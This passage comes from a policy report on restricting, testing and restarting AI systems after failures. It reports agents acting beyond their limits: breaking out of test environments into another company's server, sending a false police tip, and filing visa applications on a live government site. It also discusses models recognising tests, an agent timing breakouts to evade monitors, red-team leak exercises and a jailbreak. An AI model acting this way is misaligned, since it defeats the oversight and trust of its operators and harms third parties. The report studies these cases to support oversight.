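Unlearning is further training meant to remove knowledge from a model, but it may only teach the model to withhold that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a small open model, Zephyr-7B. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology fell from 63.7 to 31.2 per cent, where guessing would score 25. Its accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only one point. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tested for withheld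 knowledge by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. Accuracy on the rest of those facts returned to 88 per cent of its original level.

Leaving the material out of the training data seems to last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, reports that small models trained without text on biological threats still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of later training on the subject, and were no worse at unrelated tasks. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. A developer that chose this remedy after a failure would have to train a new model, which could take months, and would need another limit in the meantime.

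For the first days after a failure, restricting the system's tools, internet access and number of copies is probably the best choice, because none of these limits depends on knowing the cause. Once the developer understands the failure, the regulator can replace them with a narrower restriction, such as a classifier.

### Checking that the developer complied

An inspector can verify a return to an older model from inside the company by computing a hash of the weights file. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if any of the weights change. The inspector also has to confirm that the servers are running that file.

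Outsiders can do part of this work remotely. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts repeatedly to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and compared the distribution of answers with that from Meta's own weights. Eleven of the services gave a measurably different distribution. That doesn't prove dishonesty, because compressing a model to save money also changes its answers. A regulator could use the method on a restricted model if it had a trusted copy of the approved version or had collected a large sample of that version's answers.

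An undeclared second system is a harder problem. A company could serve the restricted model to customers and keep running the full one for its own researchers. To detect this, an inspector would have to account for all the company's computing. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, which supply 240,000 chip-hours a day, and the logs of declared work account for 200,000. If one copy of the model needs eight chips, the unexplained 40,000 chip-hours could run 208 copies around the clock. Some chips might simply have been idle, so the inspector would also want power-use records.

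In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a similar check for training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, and the developer would have to show that each snapshot belonged to a declared training run. No regulator is known to operate such a system. Until one does, an order that covers internal use depends heavily on company logs, staff willing to report a breach, and inspectors with access to the site.

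### Released weights

None of these measures works on a model whose weights the developer has published. A model with 405 billion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it, remove the classifiers or retrain the model without contacting the developer. The developer has no list of the people who have the file and no way to send them a repair.

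In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta's takedown requests removed some public links but could not delete the copies people had already made.

A regulator could still order hosting sites to remove a dangerous open model and cloud companies to stop running it. That would deter casual users and law-abiding businesses, but it would do little against the people a regulator worries about most, who could run the model on their own machines. Decisions about an open model are therefore most useful before its release. A regulator would have the same problem if someone stole a closed model's weights, which is a good reason to check security before lifting any restriction on a very capable model.

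### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose that a developer has repaired its system and runs it n times without a failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a system completes n runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 such runs, the true rate could still be about 3 per cent.

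| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Runs needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

The last column matters because a test that allows no failures will often reject a good system. A system that fails once in 10,000 runs has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. If the regulator requires 4,700 runs and allows one failure, the chance of wrongly rejecting that system falls to about 8 per cent. The regulator has to choose between these rules in advance, because otherwise a developer that fails the first test will ask for the second.

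Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If the cars did have fatal crashes, estimating the rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale, and that developers and regulators needed other methods as well.

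AI developers can test faster than car companies because they can run thousands of copies of a test at once. A set of 30,000 short conversations might take an afternoon. But if each run of a long agent task costs $100 in computing, 30,000 runs cost $3 million, and a person or a reliable program still has to judge whether each one went wrong.

The acceptable rate also depends on how much people use the system. An agent that does a million tasks a day and fails in 1 out of 10,000 will fail 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if each failure is an unwanted email, but not if it is a break-in at a hospital. No developer could run enough tests to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made this point about safety-critical software in 1993. They showed that if engineers know nothing else about a program, a period without failure justifies only about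 even odds that it will run that long again without failing.

### When clean tests prove less

The rule of three assumes that each run is an independent draw from the conditions of real use. AI tests break this assumption in several ways.

Repeating a prompt provides less evidence than testing a new one, because many of the repeats will give the same result. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. If a tester runs each of 100 prompts 30 times and the correlation is 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so the 3,000 runs provide about as much information as 194 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 per cent to about 1.5 per cent. METR's finding that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on others suggests that correlations of this size are realistic.

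The tests may also leave out the situations in which the system fails. Suppose they represent 95 per cent of real use perfectly and omit the rest. If the system fails once in ten attempts in the missing 5 per cent, its overall failure rate is at least 0.5 per cent, five times the bound that 3,000 runs without a failure appeared to establish. Running more of the same tests would never reveal these failures. For the same reason, the California DMV could learn little about closed freeways from Waymo's good average safety record.

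Test results are also harder to rely on if the model can recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate how likely each of a set of transcripts was to come from a test rather than real use. For a randomly chosen pair, one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test transcript the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. A regulator therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same in a test as in real use, although the study doesn't show that a model behaves better when it notices a test. Testers can reduce the problem by replaying real tasks and hiding the signs of a test.

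The calculation doesn't cover deliberate attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. Once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests is almost no guide to how long a skilled person would need to find that prompt. For a failed safeguard, the better evidence is a record of who tried to defeat it, what access they had, how many hours they spent, and what they found.

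A workable rule would approve one recorded combination of weights, instructions, tools and computing budget. Training changes the weights, and a new harness or standing instruction can change behaviour just as much. ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions greatly reduced attacks on infrastructure in OpenAI's tests, so if a system passed with them and they were later removed, the result would be nearly worthless. Developers update their products every few weeks and can't repeat 30,000 runs each time, so small changes would need only a shorter test on fresh tasks, while new training would need the full test.

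A developer can also pass by testing enough versions of a system. A version that fails exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 runs has a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If the developer tests 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent, and the developer could submit that version in good faith. The regulator can prevent this by requiring the developer to report every attempt, and by keeping a final set of tasks that the developer can try only once.

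### Cause analysis and the safety case

Knowing the cause of a failure can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose investigators discover that agents break out mainly when they can't solve a task and have a password within reach. Testers can recreate those conditions. If the old system broke out in 20 per cent of such runs and the repaired one never does in 300, the rate under the worst known conditions has fallen below 1 per cent. If those conditions arise in one in 1,000 real tasks, that source of failure contributes less than 1 failure per 100,000 tasks. The calculation depends on having found the right cause and on knowing how often those conditions arise.

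A safety case sets out the argument that a system is safe so that someone else can check it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments for an advanced AI system into four groups: the system is unable to cause the harm, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy enough not to try, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. A serious failure usually shows that the system can cause the harm, so the developer can then make the first argument only if it has removed that ability. Most restart cases would therefore depend on controls, supported by evidence about the system's behaviour.

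Researchers have worked out some of these arguments in detail. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) starts from the claim that a model can't help enough with cyberattacks to create an unacceptable risk. It divides this claim into particular attackers and targets, chooses test tasks to represent each, and lists what a reviewer must believe for the model's poor performance on those tasks to support the claim. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to leak data. A red team makes a version of the model try as hard as it can to leak data without being caught by the company's monitoring. The safety case must then argue that the real model would do no better than the red team's version.

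A safety case can also support a failure rate too low to test directly. If an agent attempts to break out in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks, and a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, a successful breakout should happen in fewer than 1 in a million tasks. The developer needs about 3,000 runs to support each figure, while testing the combined rate directly would take about 3 million. For the monitoring figure, those runs must be attempted breakouts, which testers would have to provoke. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if attempts in real use are no harder to catch than those in the test. A sufficiently clever agent might attempt a breakout only when it expected the monitor to miss it. Reviewers should probably spend more time on that assumption than on either number.

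The best-known criticism of safety cases comes from military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record must be safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that this is a weakness of the method, because people asked to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe.

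Supporters can reasonably reply that the Nimrod's safety case was badly done, and that an AI developer without a safety case would make the same assumptions without writing them down. A regulator could require the developer to write the case and pay a separate team, with access to the same data, to argue against it. The regulator would then have two documents to compare, and would need staff who can understand both.

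### Returning in stages

Testing in a sealed environment cannot fully reproduce real use, so the last part of the evidence has to come from limited operation. The table adapts Keystone's stepwise restart to an agent that broke out of its test environment and entered another company's server. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the developer may run | Evidence needed to enter | What sends the system back |
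|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed tests | No internet, no customers | Preserved logs; a cause analysis that lets testers reproduce the failure | Any new way out of the environment |
| 2. Internal use | 100 copies, approved sites only, hourly approval | Repair stops the reproduced failure; 3,000 clean runs by independent testers; safety case for this stage | Unauthorised access, or an undeclared change to the system |
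| 3. Vetted customers | 1,000 copies, approved sites only | 30,000 clean tasks in stage 2; an independent break-out exercise; revised cause analysis and safety case | One serious incident, or repeated near misses with the same cause |
| 4. Normal operation | No special limit | Several months of stage 3 records; independent retest of the current version; final safety case | A new serious failure, or a new version without tests |

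If each of the 100 copies in the second stage completes 30 tasks a day, the developer has 30,000 tasks after ten days. Because these are real tasks, they are less open than any benchmark to the objection that tests differ from use. But a task counts as clean only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If the monitoring catches half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean tasks rule out a failure rate of 1 in 5,000 or higher, instead of 1 in 10,000 or higher.

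In the third stage, a thousand copies would complete 30,000 tasks a day, so even a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 could mean up to three failures a day. The regulator should therefore let the system advance to that stage only if the safety case explains why a failure would stay small, for example because the agent can reach only approved sites and the developer can stop every copy within minutes.

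The conditions for moving a system back to the previous stage are most useful if the regulator writes them before the new stage begins. After a setback, the developer will have customers waiting and a plausible explanation of why this incident was different. If the move back is automatic, the regulator doesn't have to settle that argument on the first day, and the developer can still argue afterwards for lifting the restrictions quickly. The rule should be milder for near misses, because if a single one sent the system back, staff would have a strong reason not to classify events as near misses.

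The US government has adopted parts of this approach as advice. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents (NSA, 2026). As *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains, the practices include preserving evidence, finding the root cause and strengthening controls before a system resumes. They also call for a structured risk assessment, with work starting or resuming only when the developer's leadership is satisfied. The practices are voluntary and leave the decision to the developer, so they improve the evidence for a restart without giving anyone outside the company a say in it.

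The same guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. A regulator could use both definitions as triggers in a staged restart. They would not cover every failure, because the guidance treats actions that an attacker induced as instructed. They would exclude the jailbreak of Fable 5, for example, so an order about a failed safeguard would need its own definition.

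### Whether restrictions discourage reporting

A regulator learns about many failures only because the developer reports them. If reporting a failure leads to a restriction, the developer has a reason not to report failures, or to avoid looking closely for them.

Suppose a restriction would cost a company $200 million, and the regulator has a one in four chance of discovering the failure if the company doesn't report it. Hiding the failure would then cost the company $50 million on average, plus a quarter of any penalty for concealment. That penalty would have to exceed $600 million for reporting to be cheaper. The maximum under California's frontier AI law is far lower, at $1 million per violation. If the chance of discovery rose to three in four, a penalty of about $67 million would be enough.

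Companies care about more than the next fine, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed embarrassing failures they might have hidden. But the disclosures have often been late. Reuters reported that companies revealed several breakouts weeks or months after they happened, and some only after independent researchers had found them (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). Companies sometimes disclose failures late because they didn't notice them sooner, and a promise of leniency can't fix that. Hoefer says one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Another model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when the practice version failed to load.

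In many cases the companies had no duty to report. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, a Reuters explainer published by CNA in September, found no general US requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, notes that California officials thought the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's reporting threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation.

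The Trump administration first tried putting pressure on developers. In October its Super Intelligence Force told them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). A company's lawyers would see both announcements as reasons to write less down because, as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report exactly what engineers knew and when. The think tank FDD (2026) had warned in July that companies would hesitate to share information with Gold Eagle, a federal programme for finding and fixing software flaws, if it exposed them to liability.

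On 12 November the Force discussed the opposite approach. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* relays a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed official said the Force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, possibly longer, so that AI companies would report serious ones. Other accounts describe different beneficiaries. Geller writes in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that the Force wants agencies not to punish companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. The administration's statement, as reported by CNA, refers to critical infrastructure providers who come forward about weaknesses and attacks "without fear of legal consequences".

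That statement is the nearest thing to a primary source, and together with Geller's account it suggests that the relief is mainly for victims. On this reading, Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, would have benefited after the July attack. Even on Bloomberg's reading, the Force was only making a recommendation to federal agencies and can't stop a private lawsuit or a state attorney general. No published text addresses whether a developer that reported a failure could still face an operating restriction.

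Aviation has a more developed model. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and mechanics, and it removes their names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The waiver covers only the penalty, so the FAA can still ground an aircraft if a report reveals a dangerous fault. An AI regulator could similarly limit fines for failures that are reported promptly while keeping its power to restrict the system.

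This wouldn't remove the disincentive entirely, because the restriction may cost a large developer far more than the fine. The regulator could also give prompt reporters a faster review and, where that is safe, a narrower first limit. In the earlier example, if a company that reported faced a restriction costing $50 million while one caught concealing faced the full $200 million, any penalty for concealment would make reporting the cheaper choice. However, a regulator might accept too weak a limit to keep companies reporting. For a failure that could kill people, it would have to impose the stronger limit anyway and rely on inspectors, outside researchers and protected whistleblowers to learn of later failures.
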